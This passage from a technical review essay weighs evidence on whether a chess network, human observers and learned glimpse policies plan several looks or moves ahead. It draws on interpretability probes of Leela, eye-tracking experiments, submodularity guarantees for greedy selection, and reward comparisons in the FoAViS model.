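Here $h_y$ is the list of activations at square $y$, $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned in training, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe found it in 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

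The 92% result shows that the third move is easy to read from the trained network, at the same squares where patching had large effects. However, a random network is an easy baseline to beat, and the filter had kept only lines that Leela would follow. The evidence is also less complete than for Sokoban in one respect, because the chess interventions corrupt or remove information about a future move, whereas the Sokoban researchers inserted a different plan and watched the agent carry it out.

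### Further ahead, and along more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found information in the network about the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn. Probes predicted its target square poorly, though better than they did from a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's lookahead.

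A future move's effect on the network's choice depends on the pattern of squares. Cruz found the largest effects where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, and the weakest where the player's next move lands on the square the opponent has just occupied. The same patterns seemed to hold at moves three, five and seven, which suggests that the network uses one mechanism at several distances. Head L12H12 is more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't. Cruz concedes that these methods can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

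Search requires looking ahead along more than one line. To test whether Leela does this, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it chose each of two good first moves about half the time. Corrupting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other line. So the network looks ahead along both lines, at least in some positions.

The network may still not compare the two futures. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes one first move less likely raises the probabilities of the others. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, provide some evidence on this from a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into thousands of small features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, only about 7% of the features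 in the two sets combined appeared in both.

In positions where Leela clearly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and those for the rival move by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, competing routes suppress each other while the plan is forming. Whether Leela searches depends partly on whether the definition of search includes comparing final scores after separate calculations.

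### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela gets wrong because they had no reason to expect the winning line inside the network for those puzzles. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined these failures and often found the winning move inside the network.

The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so they switched off what the later layers add but kept the rescaling, then passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. The moves chosen this way improve with depth. In a tournament between layers, the second-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the complete network 2268.

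In some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move has the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not at the output. In one, black wins by giving up a rook. The sacrifice has a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, the second-to-last layer (counting from 0). At the output its probability is 12%, and the top move is a quieter rook move that leaves the game about even. Yet when the researchers gave Leela the position after the sacrifice, a separate output that estimates who will win put black's chance of winning at 97.9%.

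Such cases aren't rare among hard puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues used a somewhat stricter version of the earlier filter and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. They required Leela to play the rest of the line correctly after being given the first move.

The obvious objection is that the middle layers were right by luck. Early layers tend to favour captures and checks, and in the forgotten puzzles about 77% of the correct moves are checks and 78% are captures. A crude preference for forcing moves could therefore find many of them without any lookahead. To find out, the researchers repeated all three tests on the forgotten puzzles:

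- Patching the third move's target square again had an outsized effect in the middle and later layers.
- Removing the one important weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- The probe reached up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

In a further test, the researchers removed that one weight in L12H12 on the forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed lookahead and the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13. The correct move was no longer the favourite in 29.9% of them, so lookahead sometimes decides the intermediate answer. In the other 70%, the answer may rest on other connections or partly on simpler preferences.

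### What overrules the lookahead

The change happens late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the favourite after the final layer's attention heads, and only the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, displaces it. The moves suggest a reason, since 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice and Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases.

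Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took hand-written formulas for qualities such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish, another chess program. For a quality $c$, they calculated how much layer $\ell$'s choice of moves would change it on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent. Later layers give more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

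The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's output. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost at the best setting.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that the intervention simply releases a suppressed answer. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles favor aggressive moves, so a network that plays more aggressively should do better on them whether or not it had already found the solution. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements its caution. They ran their causal tests on only one network, although forgotten puzzles appear in several other versions of Leela.

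Training would have favoured the correct move over the cautious one if the forgotten puzzles had come up. Leela's network learns to match the results of the search program, which spends more of its effort on moves that look better. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the correct move. The final layer also helps on the puzzles that Leela solves, so the network most likely learned a cautious habit that works well in ordinary games but fails on rare sacrifices.

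Lin and colleagues found something similar in their newer network, in a position where white can give checkmate immediately. The network gave the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they switched off a single feature that detects a white pawn near the white king, the mating move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the network's original preference to its giving too much weight to defence. This is only one position, and a mate in one needs hardly any lookahead, but here too a defensive feature outweighed a winning move that the network had partly detected.

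This result complicates the view that a component's internals settle whether it looks ahead. If a fixation policy worked like Leela, engineers could decode a plan from it and still mispredict its next look, because a later layer could override the plan. An experimenter could also make the reverse mistake, concluding that a plan has no effect because altering the activations that encode a later look leaves the next fixation unchanged. The plan may still have raised or lowered scores in the priority map without changing which location ranked first, so the experimenter would need to measure the scores as well as the fixation.

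## The view that behaviour decides: first looks that depend on how many looks remain

Leela can find a winning line in its middle layers and then play a different move, so anyone who mainly wants to know what a system will do might prefer to study its choices. This requires no access to the network. It also avoids a weak point of the Sokoban probes, which relied on a guess about what form a plan takes inside the network. However, it is hard to find a choice that a myopic policy would never make.

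One way to test whether a system looks ahead is to change the number of looks it gets. This number affects the value of later looks but not the immediate gain from the first, which is all that a myopic policy maximizes. So if the system's first look differs between two trials with the same belief and reward but a different number of looks, it isn't following a myopic policy.

### Four cells and two looks

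A target lies in one of four cells in a row, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and each look covers two adjacent cells. With one look, the best choice is the middle pair, which contains the target with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for either outer pair.

With two looks, the greedy policy still starts in the middle. Its second look can add only one new cell, so it ends at 0.8. A planner takes the two outer pairs and covers everything:

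$$\text{greedy: } 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad \text{planner: } 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.$$

The planner gives up 0.1 on its first look to gain 0.2 by the end. Someone who saw only the first look might think the choice was a mistake.

An unchanged first look is much less informative. With three looks, the greedy policy also covers all four cells, so a planner gains nothing by avoiding the middle if only the final result counts. It does gain if speed counts, because a search that starts with an outer pair takes 1.5 looks on average and one that starts in the middle takes 1.6. The experimenter therefore has to choose a layout, a number of looks and a reward for which the two policies disagree. Such cases may not be common, and for covering problems like this one, guarantees limit how much worse greedy selection can do than planning.

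### Models that choose one look at a time

The best-known models of human search are myopic. Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, worked out how an ideal searcher would find a small striped patch in visual noise. They first measured how well two observers could see the patch at various distances from the centre of gaze. The ideal searcher has the same eyesight. After $T$ looks, it believes with probability $p_i(T)$ that the target is at location $i$, and it chooses the next fixation $k$ by

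$$k_{T+1} = \arg\max_k \sum_i p_i(T)\, P(\text{correct} \mid i, k),$$

where the last term is the chance of naming the target's location correctly after looking at $k$. The formula contains nothing about any look after that one.

When the target could be at any of 85 locations, the two observers needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher and did far better than a searcher that looked at random. But a searcher that always fixated the most likely location was only 0.5 to 2 fixations slower than the ideal one. Both the ideal searcher and this one follow myopic rules. Since overall performance hardly distinguishes them, it is unlikely to distinguish a myopic rule from a plan.

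The ideal searcher also behaves in ways that seem far-sighted. It shows inhibition of return, because looking at a spot lowers the probability of finding the target nearby. It sometimes makes a long jump into an unlikely region and then goes back to a likelier one. The one-step rule produces this seemingly planned detour because ruling out an unexplored region can be the quickest way to raise the probabilities elsewhere. Gaze that seems strategic is therefore poor evidence of planning unless a myopic model fails to reproduce it.

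Some early models did take later looks into account. Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Infomax Control of Eye Movements*, designed a controller that learns where to look from its own experience of gathering information. Ahmad and Yu (2013), in *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give its objective as the expected uncertainty summed over all the remaining looks. A controller with that objective isn't myopic, which distinguishes it from Najemnik and Geisler's searcher, although both choose informative looks. Butko and Movellan explored the controller's properties in simulation, which leaves open whether people choose their looks this way.

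### One or two looks at an irregular shape

Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019), in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, tested that question with an experiment much like the four cells. Sixteen people searched for a small striped disc inside an irregular shape on a screen. The shape's outline was always visible, but the screen showed its interior only within 6.5 degrees of where they were looking. Half the trials contained a target. People detected 98.2% of the targets that came into view, so success depended almost entirely on where they looked.

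The search lasted either 250 milliseconds, enough for one saccade (a rapid jump of the eyes), or about 550 milliseconds, enough for two. Each block of 100 trials used a single duration, so participants knew how many looks they would get. In both conditions, the shape appeared 750 milliseconds before they were allowed to move their eyes, and the search time started only when their gaze crossed an invisible line on the way to the shape. A difference in the first look was therefore unlikely to come from having to decide in a hurry.

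The chance of finding the target is proportional to the area of the shape that the looks cover. With two looks, the myopic model picks the best first fixation and then the best second one, given the first. The planning model picks the pair together:

$$\text{myopic: } f_1 = \arg\max_{f} P(\text{correct} \mid f), \quad f_2 = \arg\max_{f} P(\text{correct} \mid f_1, f);$$

$$\text{planning: } (f_1, f_2) = \arg\max_{f,\,f'} P(\text{correct} \mid f, f').$$

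Hoppe and Rothkopf generated random shapes, ran both models on them, and selected four. On two shapes, the models' fixations are practically the same. On the other two, the planning model starts in a different place when it has two looks instead of one, while the myopic model starts in the same place either way. The first two shapes serve as a control. If a longer search simply changed how people move their eyes, their first fixations would probably shift on those shapes too.

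People's first fixations shifted in the predicted direction on the two shapes where planning predicts a shift, but by slightly less than predicted. There was no significant difference on the other two shapes.

To compare the models more closely, the researchers extended both with known features of human vision: a cost for long saccades, blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, and the eye's tendency to stop a little short of its target. They scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion,

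$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $N$ is the number of observations. A lower score is better. The planning model beat the myopic one by 139, and the researchers count any difference above 4.6 as decisive. Even with no parameters fitted for saccade cost or undershoot, the planning model beat the fully extended myopic model by 59, so its success doesn't come from added flexibility.

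These figures come from 2,313 of the 6,400 trials. Hoppe and Rothkopf left out all trials with a target, because finding it changes what a person does next. They also left out the 17% of trials in which people made the wrong number of looks. On the two control shapes, which each have two separate parts, people used more than one strategy, and the analysis included only the most frequent one. This selection was unnecessary for the shapes that produced the shift.

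The result is good evidence against the myopic models in the comparison, but weaker evidence for the planning model's particular calculation, because with only four shapes a simpler rule might predict much the same fixations. For example, people might aim for the middle when they have one look and towards one end when they have two. Hoppe and Rothkopf did not include a rule like this among their models.

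They also point out that the experiment can't distinguish open-loop from closed-loop planning. In open-loop planning, a person settles on a sequence of looks without considering what each will reveal. In closed-loop planning, the person works out in advance how the next look should depend on the result of the last. When the first look at a shape finds nothing, the best second look is already fixed, so an open-loop plan is enough. The arrow picture would be a better test of closed-loop planning.

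### Later work, and people who search badly

A direct replication would be valuable because much of the case rests on one task and sixteen people. Rothkopf and Hayhoe's (2025) review, *Computational elements of natural vision*, describes the experiment but cites no replication in its discussion of gaze planning. It lists how many looks people plan ahead, and under what conditions they plan at all, as questions for future research. Constantin Rothkopf is an author of both papers, so the review isn't an independent assessment. The review also describes related evidence that people walking on rugged ground choose paths that are flatter over about the next five steps than neighbouring paths, which suggests that they plan sequences of steps.

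*Modeling eye movement in dynamic interactive tasks for maximizing situation awareness* applies a similar idea to displays that change while people use them. Its model chooses fixations based on the reward of the whole sequence, and the paper compares it with a greedy model by how often each predicts a look at each part of the display. This is a less direct test of looking ahead than checking whether the first look changes with the number of looks that remain.

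Other studies have found that people choose their looks badly. In *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (2012), Morvan and Maloney tested a single look rather than a sequence. Three grey squares appeared in a row, and the observer could make one saccade to one of them. A white dot then appeared in the left or right square, never the middle one, and the observer reported whether it was near the top or the bottom.

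When the squares are close together, the middle is the best place to look because both sides are visible from it. When they are far apart, it is better to gamble on one side. If $\psi(e)$ is the chance of a correct answer at distance $e$ from the centre of gaze, and $d$ is the distance between neighbouring squares, then

$$P_{\text{middle}} = \psi(d), \qquad P_{\text{side}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\psi(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi(2d).$$

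Morvan and Maloney measured $\psi$ for each person and calculated the distance at which that person should switch from the middle to a side. None of the four observers switched at that distance or any other. Two observers in a second experiment, with squares of varying size, didn't adapt either. These choices cost people an average of 9% of their expected winnings. When the researchers told them where to look, their winnings rose to the predicted maximum.

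Hoppe and Rothkopf suggest that some earlier findings of poor search could be the result of planning, since a planner's first look may seem poor when judged on its own. Planning can't explain this case, because the observers had only one look.

A more likely explanation is that Morvan and Maloney's task required observers to take account of how sharply they see away from the centre of gaze, whereas in the search for the disc, the screen showed people how much each look would cover. People may be able to plan two looks when they can see what a look covers, yet choose even one badly when they have to estimate it.

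The time available may matter too. Ghahghaei and Verghese (2015), in *Efficient Saccade Planning Requires Time and Clear Choices*, showed five observers a ring of six striped patches for 900 milliseconds. Any number of the patches could be targets, and the observers had to mark every target. Some patches were easy to identify without looking straight at them, so the efficient strategy was to use the available looks on the faint ones, but most observers looked at both kinds equally often.

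Some participants chose better when the researchers removed the noise from the clear patches and made everyone wait 200 milliseconds before the first saccade. Others still made as many saccades as they could and were not very selective about where they looked. Across the experiments, conditions with more efficient looks also had longer delays before the first saccade. Ghahghaei and Verghese conclude that choosing informative locations takes deliberate planning.

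The delay could be a sign of looking ahead, because a stored habit ought to be quick, but people also take longer over difficult visual judgements, and choosing the most uncertain patch requires no thought about later looks. In Morvan and Maloney's experiment, slower decisions were no better than fast ones. The ring experiment does offer a possible reason why people did well on the irregular shapes, where they had at least 750 milliseconds to study the outline before they moved.

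### What people may compute as they look through a maze

A shift in the first look shows that later looks affect the choice, but not how. Li, Watters and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task*, tried to infer from people's gaze what they compute. Fourteen people saw mazes, each with a marked entrance and a single unbranching path to an exit somewhere on the edge, and had to find the exit and fixate it. The test set contained 200 different mazes.

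The researchers built networks that see sharply only around the current fixation and choose where to look next. All of them had the same structure, with one output for the next eye position and another for the position of an imaginary ball rolling through the maze at constant speed. Only the training objectives differed. One network learned to bring its eye to the exit as soon as possible, and another learned to predict the ball's position:

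$$L_{\text{exit}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{p}^{\,\text{eye}}_i - p^{\text{exit}}\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{p}^{\,\text{ball}}_i - p^{\text{ball}}_i\big)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $p$ is a true position and $\hat{p}$ is one of the network's outputs. A third network was trained on a weighted mixture of the two, and none of the networks were trained on people's gaze paths.

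Li and colleagues then measured how far each network's gaze path was from people's, both by the distance between nearest points and by the area between the paths. Lower numbers mean greater similarity:

| Compared with human gaze | Distance between nearest points | Area between paths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network trained to reach the exit | 0.987 | 1.135 |
| Network trained on both objectives | 0.848 | 0.811 |
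| Network trained to predict the ball | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| Other people | 0.762 | 0.750 |

The ball-predicting network was the most similar to people. On average, it was closer to them than they were to each other, which can happen when a model varies less than people do. Its training objective did not directly constrain where it looked, so it learned to follow the path because this helped it predict the ball. Li and colleagues suggest that people solve the task by mental simulation, imagining something moving through the maze.

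Their comparison gives some support to this idea, but it can't rule out that people merely traced the path by eye without imagining a ball, which would probably produce similar gaze. The researchers also set the ball's speed from the human data, using the average length of path that people covered per saccade. This probably helped the ball-predicting network make jumps similar in size to people's. The exit network had no comparable help, and its large jumps were among its most obvious differences from people.

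People also cut corners more than the ball-predicting network did, and Li and colleagues trained only one copy of each network for the main comparison. Even if people do simulate a ball, its path offers no choices, so simulating it is different from comparing possible sequences of looks. Fitting models to gaze can favour one account of the viewer's computation over another, but the result depends heavily on which models the researchers built.

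### Far-sighted habits

The main objection to behavioural evidence is that the system may be following a trained habit, as it could with the arrow pictures. For the four cells, the habit could be a two-entry table: start in the middle with one look, and at the left with two. A system that follows this table passes the test without representing the second look or its likely result.

Real models of gaze also work this way. Ahmad and Yu built a search model that penalises time, errors and gaze shifts. They did all the planning before the search began, applying a Bellman equation repeatedly until they had the best action for every belief on a fine grid. During a search, the program only updates its belief and looks up the matching action.

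Vasilyev (2017), in *Optimal control of eye-movements during visual search*, obtained a similar result by training. A simulated searcher learned by policy gradient to minimise the total time to find a target, so training took into account how each look affected the rest of the search. When choosing a fixation, the trained searcher scores each location $D$ by applying a fixed pattern of weights $K$ to its belief $p$:

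$$\text{score}(D) = \sum_l K(D - l)\, p(l),$$

where the sum runs over all possible target locations $l$. It then turns the scores into probabilities. This single weighted sum includes no prediction of later looks. Even so, the searcher found targets faster than two rules that calculate the information expected from the next look, one of which also allowed for the time the look would take.

A first look that changes with the number of looks is therefore evidence of a non-myopic policy, but it doesn't establish planning in the stricter sense applied to the Sokoban networks. Hoppe and Rothkopf use "planning" more broadly, for any choice that takes future rewards into account, and their conclusion follows directly under that definition.

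Their experiment leaves some room for habit as an explanation. Each participant did 400 trials with four shapes, or about 50 trials for each shape at each duration, which is enough practice to learn a good starting point for each combination. Hoppe and Rothkopf reply that people adopted the strategy after only about a minute of practice. This makes slow learning by trial and error less likely, but the main analysis uses average landing positions, so it can't show whether the shift was there on a person's first encounter with a shape. Even if it was, it might reflect a lifelong habit of spreading out looks when there is time for several.

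A defender of behavioural evidence can answer by testing situations for which training provided no habit. Morvan and Maloney partly did this by randomly mixing the distances between squares, to prevent observers from learning through repeated reward which look worked best for each distance. A similar test in the two-look task would mean mixing the durations, announcing the number of looks before each trial, and using every shape only once.

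The new situations should also be ones where simple rules fail. One example is a row of six cells with probabilities 0.25, 0.05, 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.25, where each look covers two adjacent cells, as before. A system that has learned from the four-cell row to take the two ends whenever it has two looks will find the target with probability 0.6. The best two looks are the middle pair and one end, which find it with probability 0.7, and the greedy policy does equally well. A system that takes the ends of the four-cell row but includes the middle of the six-cell row is therefore following neither the greedy policy nor the rule of always taking the ends. A larger set of layouts could rule out more elaborate rules.

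To test an artificial system this way, the number of looks must be one of its inputs. If it always took the same number in training and receives no signal that the number has changed, it can't adapt its first look, even if its policy is far-sighted. Training one copy for one look and another for two doesn't solve the problem, since their first looks may differ only because each copy learned a different habit. The test needs a single system that handles different numbers of looks, and it must include some combinations of layout and number that were absent from training.

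Success on such combinations still wouldn't rule out every stored rule. A network might learn a smooth relationship between probabilities, number of looks and best fixation, and apply it to cases that fall between its training examples. This becomes less plausible the further the new cases are from the old ones, but no finite set of tests excludes it. Someone who judges by behaviour may reply that it makes little practical difference, since we should expect a system to look ahead if it chooses like a planner in every new situation we can devise. Someone who judges by internals will want to know what it does in the situations we didn't think of. Nobody can list the situations a person has met before, but the designer of an artificial agent can keep such a list and use it to choose the tests.

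## The view that choosing one look at a time is enough

A sceptic looks at how a fixation policy was trained before testing it for planning with probes or unfamiliar layouts. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so if greedy looks already earn nearly all the reward available, it does little to teach the network to plan. Where a far-sighted choice does earn more, the network can learn it as a habit, as Vasilyev's simulated searcher did with a single weighted sum.

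This argument depends on how much a greedy policy loses. The loss has a proven upper limit for some tasks, and experiments with FoAViS give some idea of its size on photographs.

### Diminishing returns

Let $F(A)$ be the value of a set of looks $A$, for example the probability that at least one of them covers the target. $F$ is submodular if a new look $f$ adds at least as much to a small set of looks as it would to any larger set that contains the small one:

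$$F(A\cup\{f\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{f\})-F(B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B.$$

Looks often have this property because they overlap, so the fifth look at a face usually reveals less than the first. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, recount a result that Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978. If $F$ is submodular, is zero when there are no looks, and never falls when the system takes another look, then the greedy policy reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best set with the same number of looks.

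For two looks the guarantee is 75%, and the proof is short. Let $F^*$ be the value of the best pair, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be what the greedy policy has reached after one look and after two. The looks in the best pair are together worth no more than the sum of their separate values, so one of them is worth at least half of $F^*$ by itself. The greedy policy starts with the most valuable single look, which means that $F_1\ge F^*/2$. Adding the best pair to that look would bring the total to at least $F^*$, so one member of the pair must close at least half of the remaining gap. The greedy policy's next choice does no worse:

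$$F_2\;\ge\;F_1+\tfrac12\,(F^*-F_1)\;=\;\tfrac12F^*+\tfrac12F_1\;\ge\;\tfrac34F^*.$$

In the row of four cells, the greedy policy found the target with probability 0.8 and the planner with probability 1, so greedy selection stayed just above this limit. It can also reach the limit exactly. If each cell had probability 0.25, all three pairs of adjacent cells would tie for the first look, and a greedy searcher that chose the middle pair would find the target with probability 0.75.

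The guarantee falls to 70% for three looks and 68% for four, but never below 63%. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm, including one that plans, can guarantee a larger share for every problem of this kind. A planner can still do better on a small problem like the four cells, where it has only three pairs of looks to compare.

Golovin and Krause also describe a way to limit how much planning could add in a particular case. After the greedy policy has made its $k$ looks, we add up the $k$ largest gains that single further looks would bring. The best possible set of $k$ looks can't beat the greedy result by more than that sum. In the four cells, the greedy policy has 0.8 and only one remaining look would add anything, 0.2, so the ceiling is 1, which the planner reaches. If the sum were tiny on another task, we would know without building a planner that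 planning could add almost nothing.

### When one look changes the value of another

The classic guarantee covers a fixed set of looks, but a system can usually choose each look after seeing the result of the last. Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to this situation. A task is adaptive submodular if further observations never raise the expected gain from a look the system hasn't taken yet. When, in addition, no look has a negative expected gain, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of looks, even if the best policy chooses each look based on earlier results.

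A learned policy will rarely find the greedy look exactly, and the theorem allows for this. If each look brings at least $1/\alpha$ of the best expected gain available, then $\ell$ such looks achieve at least a share

$$1-e^{-\ell/(\alpha k)}$$

of the value of the best policy with $k$ looks. Looks that are half as good as the greedy ones ($\alpha=2$) lower the guarantee to 39%, and doubling their number restores it to 63%. For a designer who can afford a few extra glimpses, this may be an easier solution than planning.

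The adaptive condition is easy to violate. Even the four cells violate it, because finding the left pair empty raises the chance of finding the target in the right pair from 0.5 to 1. The violation is harmless there, since a search that stops when it finds the target amounts to a fixed list of looks, which the classic result covers. It matters in the arrow picture, because a corner is worth four times as much once the arrow has pointed to it. As a result, the greedy policy gets half the planner's information, well below 75%.

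Whether the condition holds also depends on the objective. Golovin and Krause prove that it holds when each test rules out some hypotheses and the value is the total probability of those ruled out. A system with this objective would look at the arrow first, because the arrow rules out 75% of the possible scenes and a corner only 41% on average. But Satsangi and colleagues note that information gain is not known to be adaptive submodular, and the arrow picture shows that information about the digit alone does not have this property. They also note that the theory assumes the scene doesn't change between looks.

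So the theory gives the sceptic only limited support. A guarantee of 63% or 75% leaves plenty of room for a planner to do better, as one does in the four cells. The sceptic also needs evidence from trained systems that looks at real images are much closer to the ideal case than to the worst one.

### A policy that gets no credit for later looks

FoAViS uses a discount factor of zero, so its policy isn't rewarded for looking ahead. Even so, it leaves a planner little room to improve accuracy on two of the tasks that Hassler and colleagues tested. In one, a handwritten digit lies among five letters on a larger canvas. FoAViS identifies the digit in 99.4% of images with four glimpses, compared with 99.5% for a similar network that processes the entire image at once. On ImageNet, the figures are 68.5% and 70.5%. The full-image network isn't a strict ceiling, because it differs from FoAViS in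 more than its input, but choosing glimpses better is unlikely to add more than a couple of points.

There is more room for improvement when the system must label every pixel of a scene. On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes, FoAViS scores 24.3 for overlap between its regions and the correct ones, compared with 30.7 for the full-image network. Planning might close part of this gap, but Hassler and colleagues suggest other causes, including a memory that updates each location separately, which limits how information from different glimpses can combine.

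The looks seem purposeful. The ImageNet policy concentrates on a ring around the centre, where photographs of single objects tend to have their informative parts. The policies for labelling pixels spread out towards the sides, make longer jumps, and look less often at the top and bottom, which often show only sky or ground. These differences come from training the same architecture on different tasks, with credit for one look at a time, and were not programmed in.

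The policy also shows inhibition of return. Hassler and colleagues let models trained with four glimpses take ten, and tracked the priority map's score for each visited location before and after the visit. On photographs, the score rose before the visit, fell sharply just after it, and then partly recovered. Training included no penalty for revisiting a location. A greedy policy doesn't need one, because looking again at a place it has just seen in detail would add little information.

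On the digit among letters, the policy finds the digit and then keeps returning to it, presumably because nowhere else in the image is worth looking at. Hassler and colleagues mention that a model of visual search published by Pourrahimi and Bashivan in 2025 also avoids going back to places it has already looked, without a specific reward or penalty for doing so. Since a zero discount is enough to produce this avoidance, we can't use it to tell whether that model, or any other, was trained to take later looks into account.

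A location's score can rise several looks before the system goes there, so the priority map probably contains information that a probe could use to predict later fixations. A simpler explanation than planning is that the map ranks many places at once, and a place moves up the ranking as the system visits the ones above it. Similarly, a shopping list sorted by urgency predicts what someone will buy third, although nobody has worked out how the third purchase depends on the first two.

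Another result suggests that the exact order and position of looks may not matter much. Hassler and colleagues trained copies of the system on the same task from different random starting points, then gave them identical histories of looks. The copies' preferred next looks were at least 20% of the image's width apart on average. If many sequences work about equally well, comparing them has little benefit. But all the copies had learned under a zero discount, so their similar performance doesn't rule out a carefully coordinated sequence that would do better.

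People tend to make a long jump to a new region, then short ones to explore it. None of the models, including FoAViS, shows this pattern more than randomly placed looks would. A far-sighted objective might encourage it, but so might letting fixations vary in duration, which is the explanation Hassler and colleagues propose.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted credit on the same photographs

Hassler and colleagues also compared two ways of rewarding looks. They took a model that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs from random looks and froze it, so that it could no longer change. Then they trained new policy heads to choose looks for this frozen model. Under the per-step rule, each look earned the drop in loss that it produced. Under the terminal rule, every look earned the same reward, the negative of the loss after the fourth and last glimpse. They trained two policy heads with each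 rule and averaged the results. The frozen model's accuracy was:

| Glimpses | Random looks | Terminal reward | Per-step reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 58.89% | 58.89% | 58.89% |
| 2 | 61.17% | 63.12% | 63.47% |
| 4 (as in training) | 63.54% | 65.27% | 65.89% |
| 6 | 64.65% | 64.97% | 66.50% |
| 8 | 65.26% | 64.56% | 66.57% |
| 10 | 65.80% | 64.21% | 66.58% |

The terminal rule is equivalent on average to the per-step rule with a discount factor of 1. The undiscounted drops in loss sum to $L_t-L_T$, which differs from the terminal reward, $-L_T$, only by $L_t$, the loss before the look.

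A term that the choice can't affect makes no difference to the average policy gradient. To see this, multiply $L_t$ by the gradient of the log probability, as the training rule does, and average over all possible fixations. Because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, the probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_f \pi_\theta(f\mid H_t)\,L_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(f\mid H_t)
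= L_t\,\nabla_\theta\sum_f\pi_\theta(f\mid H_t)
= L_t\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, use the same argument in the mathematics of their system, AdaptiveNN. So apart from noise and reward scale, the experiment compares $\gamma=0$ with $\gamma=1$, the two ends of the range.

The short-sighted rule was more accurate than the policy trained with the terminal reward after two glimpses, and its lead had grown by four. If the terminal reward had taught the policy to give up something on an early look for the sake of a later one, the policy should have been less accurate after two glimpses but more accurate after four.

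At ten glimpses, the policy trained on the terminal reward did worse than looking at random. This is weaker evidence about planning than the result at four, because the terminal reward is based on the loss after the fourth glimpse and gives the policy no guidance about a fifth. The per-step policy wasn't trained beyond four glimpses either, but picking the most useful next look still makes sense there. Greedy selection therefore has the practical advantage that the system doesn't need to know when it will have to stop.

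### Reasons to doubt the comparison

At four glimpses, the per-step rule had a small average lead of 0.62 points over the other rule (0.22 with one random seed and 1.02 with the other). With only two policy heads per rule, we can't exclude that they would perform equally well over many runs. The lead at ten glimpses is more consistent, at over two points for both seeds.

Noise may account for much of the gap. The final loss on a hard photograph is high wherever the system looks, so the terminal reward makes every look seem bad, just as it makes every look at an easy photograph seem good. It also credits each look with the effects of the others. The gradient is still correct on average, but training needs more examples to estimate it. Hassler and colleagues subtracted a baseline in these runs, which should remove some of the noise, and they do not settle what causes the gap. A fairer test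 would reward the far-sighted policy with $L_t-L_T$, which has the same average gradient but removes much of the difference between easy and hard photographs. It would also include discount factors between 0 and 1.

The decline beyond four glimpses could also be a general effect of training on the end result. Hassler and colleagues found a similar decline in models that looked only at random places. These models had no policy to train, so far-sighted looking can't explain their decline. When the training loss counted only the answer after the fourth glimpse, accuracy fell from 63.81% at four glimpses to 63.18% at 20. When it counted the answer after every glimpse, accuracy rose from 62.92% to 65.73%.

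Freezing the model makes the comparison cleaner because any difference in accuracy must come from the looks. But it may put planning at a disadvantage. The frozen model had learned to combine glimpses of random places, and a coordinated sequence of looks might help only if the memory had learned to use it. A full comparison would train the entire system under each rule.

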